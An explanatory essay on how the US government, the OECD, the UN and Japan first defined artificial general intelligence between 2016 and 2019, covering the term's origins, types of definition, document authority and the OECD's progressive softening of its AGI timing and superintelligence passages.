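# Early international policy definitions of artificial general intelligence

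## What artificial general intelligence means and who writes international definitions of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do all, or nearly all, of the intellectual tasks humans can do. Researchers, companies and governments word the definition differently and set different thresholds, and the choice of threshold can determine whether AGI looks decades away or already here. Since 2016, international organisations have also had to say what AGI is, when it might come and whether governments should care. These organisations include the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries.

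Most official texts place AGI between narrow AI and superintelligence. Narrow AI does one task or a few, such as diagnosing illness or driving a car (Glenn, 2025, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*). AGI would be a single system that could do many kinds of work and learn more, like a shop employee who can keep the accounts, calm an angry customer, and learn to plan deliveries. Superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. It might, for example, find a cure for an untreatable disease within hours of a doctor describing it. The survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) distinguishes AGI from superintelligence because AGI does not mean an all-knowing or all-powerful machine.

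Today's chatbots fit this scheme badly because they can write, translate and program, which makes "narrow" a poor description. Many lawmakers prefer the term "general-purpose AI", which implies nothing about human-level ability.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud prepared it as a poster for a nanotechnology conference. The paper is about the military consequences of molecular manufacturing, in which machines build things molecule by molecule and can copy themselves. Gubrud's main worry was an arms race in which two rival powers with such machines could each multiply their arsenals within days, so neither could risk starting late.

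Gubrud saw AI as a second route to the same danger. He thought people limit how much a country can produce and how hard it can fight, because they tire, make mistakes and resist "futile arms races", and that a general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit. His definition of advanced AGI reflects this concern. It covers systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that can acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a human mind. Such systems had to be able to replace a person in running a mine or factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

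Some later retellings of Gubrud's sentence omit its military and industrial test. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) keeps the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes the sentence without the words "industrial or military" and does not mark the cut. Without those words, it reads like a general statement about minds, but Gubrud was writing about which jobs a state at war could take away from people.

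Few people noticed the phrase in 1997, and it came into wider use through a book title. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would cause offence, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In an interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled that the name "lacked a certain pizazz" but was the best suggestion he got. The DeepMind paper, which Legg co-wrote, dates his idea to 2001 and describes it as independent of Gubrud. Goertzel also says he learned of the 1997 paper only some years later.

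The editors could have used "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. Goertzel gives two reasons for avoiding it. Its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd name for a program like Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Gubrud and most later writers use "AGI" without making any such claim. Goertzel was less happy with the word "general", since no real system will ever be equally good at every kind of problem. How general a system must be to count as AGI is still disputed.

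### Three types of definition

A human-comparison definition uses human ability as the threshold for AGI, as in Gubrud's "rival or surpass the human brain". A panel of experts writing for the UN General Assembly in 2025 also used this kind of definition, describing AGI as AI "capable of matching or surpassing human intelligence across a broad range of tasks", according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

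Definitions based on human-level intelligence are the easiest type to understand and perhaps the hardest to apply, because people differ so much. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities, and no standard human to compare with. Humans also aren't especially general, since they fail at large sums that any computer can do easily. The paper concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a criterion.

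A definition of human-level AI can specify which people to compare the machine with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same tasks as the machine under the same conditions. The meaning of "human-level" then depends heavily on the sample and the score required. The term could describe a system that beats the sample's median or one at its 99th percentile, and these are very different machines.

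An ability-list definition names the faculties that AGI must have. The OECD's 2019 wording is of this type and includes judgement and creativity. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any one of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Lists are useful for diagnosis because a tester can check each item and see what is missing. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) records the standing complaints that such lists are never complete and that a set of separate skills is not obviously the same as general intelligence.

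The abilities left out of a list can matter as much as those included. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) deliberately omits motor skills and touch, so a system could fully satisfy it without being able to change a tyre. Burnell and colleagues have no separate entry for creativity, which they consider hard to isolate and score, though they cover some of the thinking behind it.

A breadth definition requires only adequate performance over a wide range of tasks. The formal standard from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, takes this approach. So, for the most part, did Goertzel and Pennachin's book, where AGI had to "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and learn to solve new ones, with no human in the comparison. (The book also required some self-understanding and self-control, which belong on an ability list.)

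It is hard to specify how broad a system's abilities must be to count as general. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated how well a system performs from how broadly it performs, but they allowed only two levels of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to having only two levels and proposed five. An agent at the fourth level can handle most human cognitive domains, and one at the fifth can handle all of them. A definition that specifies breadth only as "a wide range" could start at either of these levels, or lower.

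Suppose a town council uses one program for nearly all its work. The program answers tax questions, drafts contracts, translates for new arrivals, plans the bus timetable and gives a first reading of X-rays at the clinic. It does each job acceptably, but not as well as the trained employee who used to do it. It also doesn't learn from its work, so a mistake that a clerk corrects on Monday happens again on Tuesday.

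This program is AGI under a definition based on breadth, but not under a list of required abilities that includes learning from experience. Whether it matches a human depends on which human the council has in mind. Most residents cannot read an X-ray or draft a contract, so the program is better than the average resident at much of what it does, but it does worse than a radiologist or a lawyer at their own work. If an engineer adds a memory so that the program retains corrections, it may meet the ability list without reading X-rays any better.

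Definitions often mix the types. Gubrud's one-sentence definition compares the machine with the brain, names abilities and sets a scope. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* sorts definitions differently, into four families, one of which is based on the ability to learn whatever a human can learn. Still, the three types are enough to explain many disagreements about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Two experts who hold the same view of the technology can give forecasts decades apart because one is forecasting a machine that does many tasks adequately and the other a machine that no specialist can beat.

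### How much authority each kind of document has

The wording of a definition is half the matter. The other half is who stands behind it, and international organisations publish texts of very unequal standing. In rough order, from least authority to most:

1. A summary of a meeting records what people said in a room. The OECD (2024) summary of the fifth meeting of its Expert Group on AI Futures, for example, has Francesca Rossi outlining "preliminary proposals" for the group's second year. An opinion in such a text belongs to the speaker.

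2. A secretariat report is the work of the organisation's permanent staff. Some of these reports go through committees of government delegates before publication and some do not. Hobbs (2026), in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*, drafted a working paper inside the OECD, and it carries a notice that nobody should report it as the organisation's official view.

3. An expert group's report gives the view of people whom an organisation has invited. The members of the advisory body that wrote the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) took part in a personal capacity, and the text represents a majority consensus that no member had to endorse in every point. Whether such a report should rank above a secretariat's is debatable. It may have better scientists behind it, but it commits no government.

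4. A recommendation is the first text on this list that governments themselves adopt. The OECD describes its Recommendations as not legally binding but as "a political commitment to the principles they contain", with an expectation that adherents will do their best to carry them out. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, notes that the OECD adopted one on AI in 2019 and amended it in 2024.

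5. A formal standard fixes terms or requirements through a recognised procedure, in which national standards bodies vote. Its use is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. It has more authority than a recommendation over what a word means, and less over what governments do.

6. A law binds. At the international level that means a treaty, such as the Council of Europe's on AI, which obliges only the parties that ratify it, or one of the rare OECD Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain.

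Labels such as "standard" can mislead readers. On the OECD's AI website, the menu above *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* describes the OECD's AI Principles as "the first IGO standard" (IGO stands for intergovernmental organisation). The Principles are part of the 2019 Recommendation, and "standard" there does not mean what it means at ISO.

Authority can also vary within a single document. The OECD may add background material when it publishes a Recommendation, and the notice in its *Recommendation of the Council on Merger Review* states that opinions in the added material are not necessarily those of member countries. A definition in the background material therefore does not have the same authority as one in the adopted text.

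Newspapers tend to oversimplify these distinctions. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* opens by saying that "the United Nations has warned" about AGI. The warning came from the 2025 expert panel that the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly had convened, as the article later explains in part. The Council consists of former presidents of the Assembly, though its name suggests a UN organ. *Observer status in the General Assembly for the Council of Presidents* (St. Aimee, Al Nafisee and Sergeyev, 2009), in which three ambassadors sought that status for it, describes it as a think tank. The sponsors withdrew the request after delegates pointed out that the Council consists of individuals, not states, according to the United Nations press release *Legal Committee Approves Draft Resolution Recommending Observer Status* (2009).

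Careful attribution takes a reporter little effort. ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance* credits the 2024 report to "a high-powered U.N. advisory body", so readers can tell immediately that it is not an agreement signed by governments.

Claims attributed to "the OECD" need the same care. Of the four staff scenarios in Hobbs, one ends with AI that broadly surpasses human capabilities by 2030, and another with AI still at about its present level. A headline that the OECD expects superhuman AI by 2030 would misrepresent one of these scenarios as a forecast by 38 governments.

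A text's rank shows who is committed to what it says, not whether it is true, so a low-ranking text can still be right. The 2025 panel included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and a reader who wants to understand AGI may learn more from them than from a text that dozens of delegations have softened.

The same person may be behind several definitions. Jerome Glenn, who runs the think tank The Millennium Project, chaired the 2025 panel. He also wrote *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, which is on the UN's website as a submission from his think tank. A year after the panel reported, he described "early AGI" as systems "equaling or surpassing human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks" in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for the Council of Presidents. This is close to the panel's wording.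 Someone searching for the UN's view of AGI could mistake these three documents for independent sources.

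## The first official definitions, 2016

In October 2016 the United States government published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which defined AGI, assessed when it might arrive, and concluded how much it should matter to policy. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The subcommittee behind the report had members from 20 departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration. The report had no force abroad, but five weeks later, at a forum in Paris, an OECD official named American work among the efforts that an OECD text on AI could build on, according to the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017).

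### The United States report

The council used "General AI" and "AGI" interchangeably for a "notional future AI system" whose apparently intelligent behaviour would be "at least as advanced as a person" across the full range of cognitive tasks. This human-comparison definition is strict because a machine that equalled people at everything except long-range planning would not meet it. The word "apparently" let the council avoid the philosophers' dispute over "strong AI". But the council did not specify which person it meant, so the required level of ability was unclear.

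The council classed the successes of its day as Narrow AI. These were programs that played strategic games, translated languages, drove cars or recognised images. It saw a "broad chasm" between these and General AI, and explained in a footnote that engineers solved each narrow problem with common tools plus some algorithms specific to that problem, so they could not extend one solution to the others. Researchers had tried for decades and made little headway.

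That reasoning depends on how engineers worked at the time, and it would weaken if a single method began to solve many unrelated problems. The council had some sense of this, and its workshops discussed how a government could tell that General AI was getting close. Some researchers suggested watching for one system that took on broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that does all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person. Others expected the field's separate methods to merge. Others pointed to particular technical obstacles, especially transfer learning, in which a program applies what it learned on one task to another. With transfer learning, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or even to write poetry in Russian.

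The council believed that General AI would not arrive "for at least decades" and presented this as the consensus of private-sector experts. In the covering letter, John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, wrote that machines with broad intelligence at or above the human level were "very unlikely" in the next 20 years, that is, before late 2036.

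The experts agreed less than the word "consensus" suggests. A footnote gives expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. The council also cited a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half the respondents gave General AI at least an even chance by 2040. To also consider it very unlikely by 2036, those respondents would have had to place nearly all of that probability between 2036 and 2040, which would be odd.

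The council considered the survey's dates highly uncertain, with some justification. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. A review of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 found that most of them expected General AI within 20 years. This record is a fair reason to distrust early dates but a weaker reason to be confident in a late one, since the council also cited a finding that technology forecasts reaching more than ten years ahead rarely did better than a coin toss.

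Apart from the date, the council gave another reason why long-term concerns about superintelligent General AI should have "little impact on current policy". It held that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The council accepted that prudence called for some attention to harmful superintelligence, but did not want this concern to be the main driver of policy.

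This argument works as long as the two lists of policies match. They stop matching once a measure is worth the expense only if the fears are right. One example is a legal limit on how capable a system a company may build, which would be expensive and do little about the privacy and security problems of 2016. The council set no capability or date at which the government should compare the lists again, but it did recommend monitoring. The subcommittee would track milestones and report to senior officials, the government would follow progress in other countries, and companies would tell the government when milestones looked close. The council also recognised that monitoring might become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

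Even some of the people most worried about superintelligence liked the result. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called it "very promising" and pointed to the support for research on longer-term capabilities. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of very advanced AI.)

### The OECD forum in Paris

The OECD held a half-day Technology Foresight Forum on 17 November 2016. Every two years, delegates to its Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) choose a technology they think governments need to understand and invite speakers to explain it. They chose big data in 2012 and the internet of things in 2014.

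On its background page for the event, the OECD gave several reasons for discussing AI. The technology already underpinned more than half of the world's financial transactions. Earlier in 2016, a program had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Experts had expected this to take at least ten more years. Leading researchers were also warning that policymakers underestimated the likely impact of AI.

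Japan also had a large part in the choice. Member countries picked the theme "with strong support" from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, opened the forum by thanking the ministry for encouraging the organisation to look at AI policy. Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, who spoke at the forum, told a Japanese government panel in his report that people had to stand in a room that usually has many empty seats (Hirano, 2016, *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム 報告*).

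The background page divided AI into two kinds. "Applied AI" systems perform specific problem-solving or reasoning tasks, and accounted for most AI use and research. The other kind was a hypothetical AGI, with which machines "in a more distant future" might be capable of "general intelligent action, like a human being". The OECD added that such machines would raise many issues, some of which science fiction had illustrated. The forum would focus on Applied AI.

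This definition is looser than the American one. "Like a human being" could mean as capable as a person or similar to a person, and the OECD did not specify how many tasks the machine would have to manage. Its timing is also vaguer, and it offered no evidence for it. In its own example, Go, experts had predicted a date about ten years too late.

Participants discussed AGI anyway. The OECD's official summary, which the speakers reviewed before its release in February 2017, reports that several participants felt policymakers "could not ignore the possibility" of it. Others wanted discussions to be realistic about time scales. They also said that AI, like natural intelligence, faces the problem of combinatorics, "the inconceivably vast number of things an intelligent system might think or do". These positions are compatible, since policymakers can prepare for a technology and still want a realistic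 estimate of when it will come.

The summary does not name the people on either side. The point about combinatorics is clearly from Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, because the same argument appears in the account of her talk. No speaker urges governments to pay attention to AGI by name in the accounts of individual talks, so that view may have come from the discussion with delegates.

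Among the invited speakers, Cyrus Hodes of The Future Society, a group at the Harvard Kennedy School, came closest to it. He listed risks to jobs, equality, privacy and security, "and even humanity". He distinguished between AI that enhances people and AI agents that would learn, adapt and operate in changing and uncertain surroundings. He said companies and governments were already racing to acquire AI, and that the first to succeed might take everything. He wanted policymakers to start a dialogue in bodies such as the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations.

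Hodes feared for humanity, but his proposals were practical: retraining workers, redistributing money from AI's winners to its losers, perhaps through a universal income, and bringing defence companies together to discuss killer robots. None of these depends on AGI, and someone worried only about jobs and weapons could accept them. His talk therefore gives the White House argument some support.

Another speaker, Tatsuya Kurosaka of Keio University, presented Japanese work on the effects of AI networks. His slides, attached to Hirano's report, list "risks of control loss", in which a runaway AI network becomes difficult or impossible for people to control, and a collapse of human-centred values caused by the "technological singularity", a supposed point at which machine intelligence quickly moves far beyond human intelligence. The OECD's account of Kurosaka's talk mentions neither. He may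 have skipped those lines, but they show that the material prepared for a forum on Applied AI was not limited to Applied AI.

### Bryson's argument that AGI is a myth

Bryson told the forum that advanced AI had already arrived and that there would be few limits to what it could do. She also called AGI a myth. These claims are consistent given what she meant by AGI.

Bryson defines intelligence as "doing the right thing at the right time". Finding the right thing requires a search through possible actions, and the search grows very quickly. Her later chapter, *The past decade and future of AI's Impact on Society*, gives the example of an agent with 100 possible actions, which has 10,000 possible two-step plans. Her lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and a Politically Sustainable Economy*, give the general rule that the computation needed is the number of options raised to the power of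 the number of acts, if one processor works through them in turn.

With 100 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years. A million such computers would finish in a little over a day, but two more steps would multiply the work by 10,000, and they would then need about 32 years. People have far more than 100 possible actions and take far more than ten steps in a day, so no machine will ever examine every option.

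But this does not rule out human-level generality. People cannot examine 10²⁰ plans either, yet they run hospitals and raise children. A limit that holds for every intelligence, natural or artificial, cannot by itself put machines below humans. Chess programs also win without examining most possible games. Bryson notes in the slides that there are more possible 35-move games than atoms in the universe, but also lists chess among the things that AI already does better than people.

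The argument does exclude unlimited intelligence, and Bryson's own writing supports this reading. In the chapter she says that people use "AGI" to mean either AI that can learn anything without limits or AI that is human-like. She rejects both ideas. She says that no amount of intelligence will solve all problems, because of combinatorics. She doubts that powerful AI will be very human-like because it will have different motivations, since evolution gave people their social drives and engineers have no need to copy them. The slides even gloss AGI as "omniscience".

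The American definition requires only that a machine perform at least as well as a person, which it could do while failing at many problems and having no human motives. Bryson's argument therefore does not count against General AI as the White House described it. It is a stronger objection to the OECD's phrase "like a human being", if that means a machine must resemble people as well as match their performance.

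Bryson has a good case against the word "general". Some ways of searching work better than others for particular purposes, so every species explores only a small part of what is possible, and its abilities reflect how it lives. Pigeons, for example, can learn to peck for food and to flap their wings to avoid a shock, but they cannot learn to peck to avoid a shock. Human intelligence has its own biases, and a definition that uses a person as the standard for generality includes those biases.

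She also said at the forum that people design AI and give each system an architecture that limits it to actions that make sense for its purpose. She writes in the chapter that no chess program has ever represented anything off the board except perhaps time. This described the systems of 2016 well enough, but it is weaker as a forecast because engineers could choose to build a system with a much wider range of information and actions.

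Bryson argues that humans cope with the size of the search by sharing it. Many people look for solutions at once, and when one of them finds something useful, they can use language to share it so that the others don't have to repeat the work. This works only if people can divide the problem between them and can recognise and pass on a solution. It also takes more resources, because doing two computations at once may halve the time but doubles the space and energy. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson (2019) extends the idea to both people and machines. It is "physically impossible to think of everything", so greater intelligence comes from reusing computation that someone, or evolution, has already done.

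In this account, machine learning mines the solutions stored in human culture. Bryson expected the gains from mining to level off soon, once machines reached the same boundary of existing knowledge as people. No individual is near that boundary in every subject, so a machine that reached it would know more than any of us. Her account of how people cope with combinatorics thus describes a way machines might reach human-level breadth, even though she offers it as part of the case against AGI.

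The main points of the OECD's summary omit the word "myth" and keep the milder statement that combinatorics constrains AI, which is easier to defend. That statement shares a sentence with the call for realistic time scales, so a reader could easily take it as a reason to expect AGI to arrive late. But the argument includes no rate of progress or date, so it cannot support a forecast in either direction.

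### Japan's eight principles and the plan for a recommendation

The Japan Times (2016) reported in April that Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, would propose basic rules for AI research to her counterparts in the G7 group of large advanced economies and call for talks involving organisations such as the OECD. The ministers met in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April, their first meeting on information and communication technology in 21 years.

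Takaichi presented eight draft principles there. Hirano later listed them for the Paris forum as transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. They were modeled on the OECD's privacy guidelines, an earlier set of non-binding principles. The draft principles applied to "AI network systems", a term that could cover anything from a few linked household devices to something far more capable.

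Controllability is the principle most closely related to fears about AGI. The Japan Times described it as making AI networks controllable by human beings. Kurosaka's slides link it to transparency, because people will find it hard to control a system whose algorithm they cannot follow. A government could apply the principle to a delivery robot without taking a view on AGI, and the principle would already be in place if something like AGI arrived.

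Takaichi did mention human-level AI at the closing press conference, where she remarked that people say AI's functionality "will some day match human intelligence", according to *Joint Press Conference* (2016) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. She gave no date, but she used the idea to explain why the G7 should work with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, on principles for AI development. Six months later, the White House treated the same prospect as a reason for research and monitoring, but held that it should otherwise hardly affect current policy.

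Accounts differ on how much the other ministers accepted. Hirano told the Japanese panel that he had described Takaichi's principles to the Paris audience as approved at Takamatsu. *How to foster the sound development of AI* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a presentation from the Japanese ministry, describes a narrower agreement among the participating countries that the G7 should lead international discussions, with a view to "non-regulatory and non-binding" guidelines.

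The documents support the narrower account, that the G7 agreed to further discussion but did not adopt Japan's eight principles. The joint declaration of the G7 (2016) ministers mentions AI in a single paragraph, among other emerging technologies, and does not include any of the eight principles as rules for AI. *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*, a list of the meeting's papers from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, labels the proposal "Distributed material" but places the declaration among the agreed results. Ed Vaizey, the British minister, praised Japan's "very sensible approach" and offered to help refine the principles, but did not adopt them.

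Japan has since claimed credit for starting that conversation. In its current AI guidelines for business, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications traces the country's contributions to G7, G20 and OECD discussions back to the Takamatsu proposal. This account has some outside support from the time. In *Artificial intelligence*, Frantz (2017), the OECD's deputy secretary-general, called Japan "a strong voice" for international dialogue and credited it with drawing attention at Takamatsu to the need for high-level principles. This is good evidence that Japan helped put AI on the OECD's agenda, but it does not show that Japan shaped what the OECD later wrote about AGI, a term the eight principles do not define.

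In Paris, Hirano applied the principles to the example of a driverless car that must choose between protecting its passengers and keeping total casualties low. He thought the audience broadly favoured the principles, and heard particular support for transparency, ethics and controllability. He was there to promote the proposal, so he may have overestimated the support, but the OECD's summary also records that participants encouraged the organisation to develop general guidelines for AI.

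Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's division on digital economy policy, closed by outlining a plan for the OECD to carry out analysis in 2017 and hold a meeting with governments, companies and others that September. If the committee's members agreed, it could then work on guidance or a draft Council Recommendation during 2018. Hirano's notes give slightly different dates, with a symposium held jointly with Japan in September or October 2017 and a committee discussion in November. Carblanc's list of challenges included employment, redistribution, security, privacy, responsibility, transparency and training, but not AGI. The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI in 2019.

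## How the OECD wrote its definition, 2017 to 2019

Cyrus Hodes, who had told the Paris forum that AI might put humanity at risk, helped to write the OECD's next account of AGI. It appeared in the *OECD Digital Economy Outlook 2017*, a survey of digital policy that the OECD (2017) published on 11 October. The OECD lists Hodes, Nicolas Miailhe and Primavera De Filippi as chapter 7's external authors. That chapter, *Technology outlook* (2017), covers AI and blockchain, the shared-database technology behind bitcoin. De Filippi is a blockchain specialist, so Hodes and Miailhe probably wrote the half on AI.

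Miailhe was president of The Future Society and Hodes was its vice-president. *The Third Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which they also published in 2017, discusses narrow and general AI in much the same order as the chapter and often in the same phrases. In 2019 the OECD shortened the chapter's passage on AGI to a text box, Box 1.1, in *The technical landscape*, the first chapter of its book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*. The box cites only the Outlook as its source.

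It is uncertain which of the two 2017 texts was finished first. The essay cites an article from February 2017, and the OECD's digital economy committee cleared the Outlook for release on 27 July. Both may come from the same draft. The essay is still the better starting point because Miailhe and Hodes wrote it under their own names and did not have to satisfy a committee of government delegates.

The OECD's *Perspectivas de la OCDE sobre la Economía Digital 2017* (2018) contains the chapter's full passage on AGI. Mexico's internet association published this Spanish translation with the OECD's permission. The OECD does not guarantee the translation, so a difference in wording, such as "may" where the English had "would", could be the translator's choice.

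### From the essay to the box

| | Miailhe and Hodes, essay, 2017 | OECD, Outlook chapter, 2017 (from the Spanish) | OECD, Box 1.1, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AGI is | A machine able to perform any intellectual task a human can | Machines capable of general intelligent action, as humans are, with a list of abilities | Machines capable of general intelligent action, with almost the same list |
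| Expert views on timing | Never, a hundred years or more, thirty, or ten | Views vary widely; AGI researchers' projections run from a decade to a century or more | "Views vary widely" |
| Date attached to its effects | "Later this century" | Perhaps at some point in the 21st century | "Perhaps sometime during the 21st century" |
| Size of its effects | Narrow AI's consequences multiplied by at least "an order of magnitude" | Those consequences greatly amplified | "Greatly amplify" |
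| What might bring it about | Machine learning and neuroscience converging over the coming decades | The same convergence, expected to have a significant impact | Nothing |
| Superintelligence | Possible "intelligence explosion", with potentially existential consequences | A speculative scenario that would threaten humanity | Nothing |
| Human intelligence as a yardstick | A warning against relying on it | Nothing | Nothing |

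Most of the softening had happened by October 2017. In 2019 the OECD mainly shortened the passage, removing the detail that had given readers some idea of the range of opinion.

Miailhe and Hodes defined AGI by comparison with humans, and attributed their definition to "a majority of experts". For the Outlook, the OECD replaced it with a looser phrase from its own papers for the 2016 forum, "general intelligent action, like a human being", and added a list of abilities. Their essay has no such list, and the Outlook chapter gives no source for it. Karine Perset and Anne Carblanc, the OECD's two contacts for its summary of the forum, also helped write the Outlook, which may explain how the phrase carried over.

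The 2019 edit then moved the comparison with humans. The Outlook describes machines that would be capable of general intelligent action, as humans are. In the box, they would simply be capable of general intelligent action, and the next sentence begins "Like humans, they would generalise and abstract learning". The comparison now applies to how the machine learns, not how well it performs. A machine that carried lessons from one field to another as people do, but did most jobs worse than a person, would have a better claim to be AGI under the box's definition than under the Outlook's.

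The Outlook and the box also omit the forum's disagreement over AGI. They attribute the call for realistic time scales to "experts" in general, although only some participants at the half-day meeting had made it, and they leave out the other participants' view that policymakers could not ignore AGI.

Some of the softening made the text more accurate. Miailhe and Hodes wrote that experts disagreed about whether AGI would ever come, but agreed that its arrival "later this century" would amplify the consequences of narrow AI. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible can agree only that it would have this effect if it arrived. The OECD's "possible advent" and "perhaps" make that condition explicit. Replacing "an order of magnitude" with "greatly" also lost little, because opportunities, risks and challenges have no unit of measurement, and the essay gives no source or calculation for the figure.

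Replacing the dates with "views vary widely" lost information. An official who read that some experts expected AGI in ten years and others thought it would never arrive might have asked who these experts were and what would follow if the first group were right. The box gives that official no reason to ask, and its next sentence is advice to be realistic about time scales, which most people would take to mean that AGI is a long way off.

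The superintelligence passage disappeared in the same edit. Miailhe and Hodes had described the hotly contested idea, popularised by Ray Kurzweil, that AI could set off an intelligence explosion as early as 2045. In this scenario, a self-improving superintelligence would follow AGI within a few decades or less. They had called for a moderate and transparent debate about the idea. The Outlook has a shorter account with the same interval between AGI and superintelligence. The 2019 box includes the claim that AGI would amplify "risks", but omits that some people thought those risks included the end of humanity.

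### The evidence for the timing

Miailhe and Hodes supported their list of dates with a footnote quoting a 2015 review by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The review had collected surveys about when human-level AI would arrive. These surveys used three kinds of question and produced rather different answers.

In seven surveys, respondents named the year by which they thought human-level AI would have a 10% chance of existing, and the year by which it would have a 50% chance. AI Impacts reported the median answers for each survey. For a 10% chance, all seven medians fell in the 2020s. For a 50% chance, they ranged from 2035 to 2050.

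In three surveys from recent decades, respondents predicted a date. The median was in the 2050s in two of them and 2085 in the third. In a small, informal survey, respondents instead estimated how far the field had come, and their answers implied more than a century of further work. Such a figure is an extrapolation. If researchers think 20 years of work covered a tenth of the distance, the other nine tenths will take 180 years at the same pace. The method fails if the pace changes.

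These figures only roughly fit the essay's list, "Never, a hundred years, thirty, ten", which sounds like four camps of similar size. In the surveys that asked for probabilities, the even-odds date was 18 to 33 years after the essay. "Thirty" was therefore close to the middle of expert opinion, and "ten" was close to the date at which the typical respondent saw a one-in-ten chance. The quoted medians do not show how many people answered "never".

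AI Impacts warned that several of the groups surveyed probably contained too many people who were unusually optimistic about human-level AI coming soon. The survey by Müller and Bostrom, which the White House had cited in 2016, has this problem. Of its 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI. People who choose to work on general intelligence are more likely than other researchers to think it achievable. The early dates may therefore be too early, but we can't tell from this by how much.

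The Outlook chapter relies on different, weaker evidence. It cites Goertzel and Pennachin's book on AGI for its range of a decade to a century or more, and attributes the projections to "the few" computer scientists active in the field. Springer published the book in November 2006, and a Temple University history of AGI research dates the start of the collection to 2001. Counted from publication, the early end of the range had passed before the Outlook came out. The editors were the chief architects of one of the AGI projects the book describes, so they had the same reason for optimism as the survey respondents. A footnote in an essay by two of the chapter's authors cites a more recent and much broader review of opinion.

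The published texts don't explain the substitution. The OECD may have preferred a book from an academic publisher to a website, or wanted a source that discussed AGI by name, since the surveys asked about "human-level AI". The box cites neither source. Its estimate of "perhaps sometime during the 21st century" is compatible with nearly every median that AI Impacts reported, but it covers 81 years, and a finance ministry would plan pensions very differently for AGI in 2035 than for AGI in 2095.

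The 10% figures were arguably the most useful ones for governments. Public authorities build flood defences against high water that has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, because the damage would be so great. If AGI would "greatly amplify" every opportunity and risk of AI, a one-in-ten chance of it in the 2020s justified some preparation, even by a government that expected it much later. This argument depends on the surveys being roughly right, and there was good reason to doubt them. But the box left out the 10% figures, so its readers could not weigh those doubts.

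### The missing warning about human intelligence

Miailhe and Hodes used the distinction between narrow and general AI but called it "problematic" because its benchmark is human intelligence, which science understands poorly. They warned that people who relied too heavily on it to judge how much AI would change society could develop "major blind spots" and miss social and economic harm. They recommended more research on where the boundary lies and how it moves.

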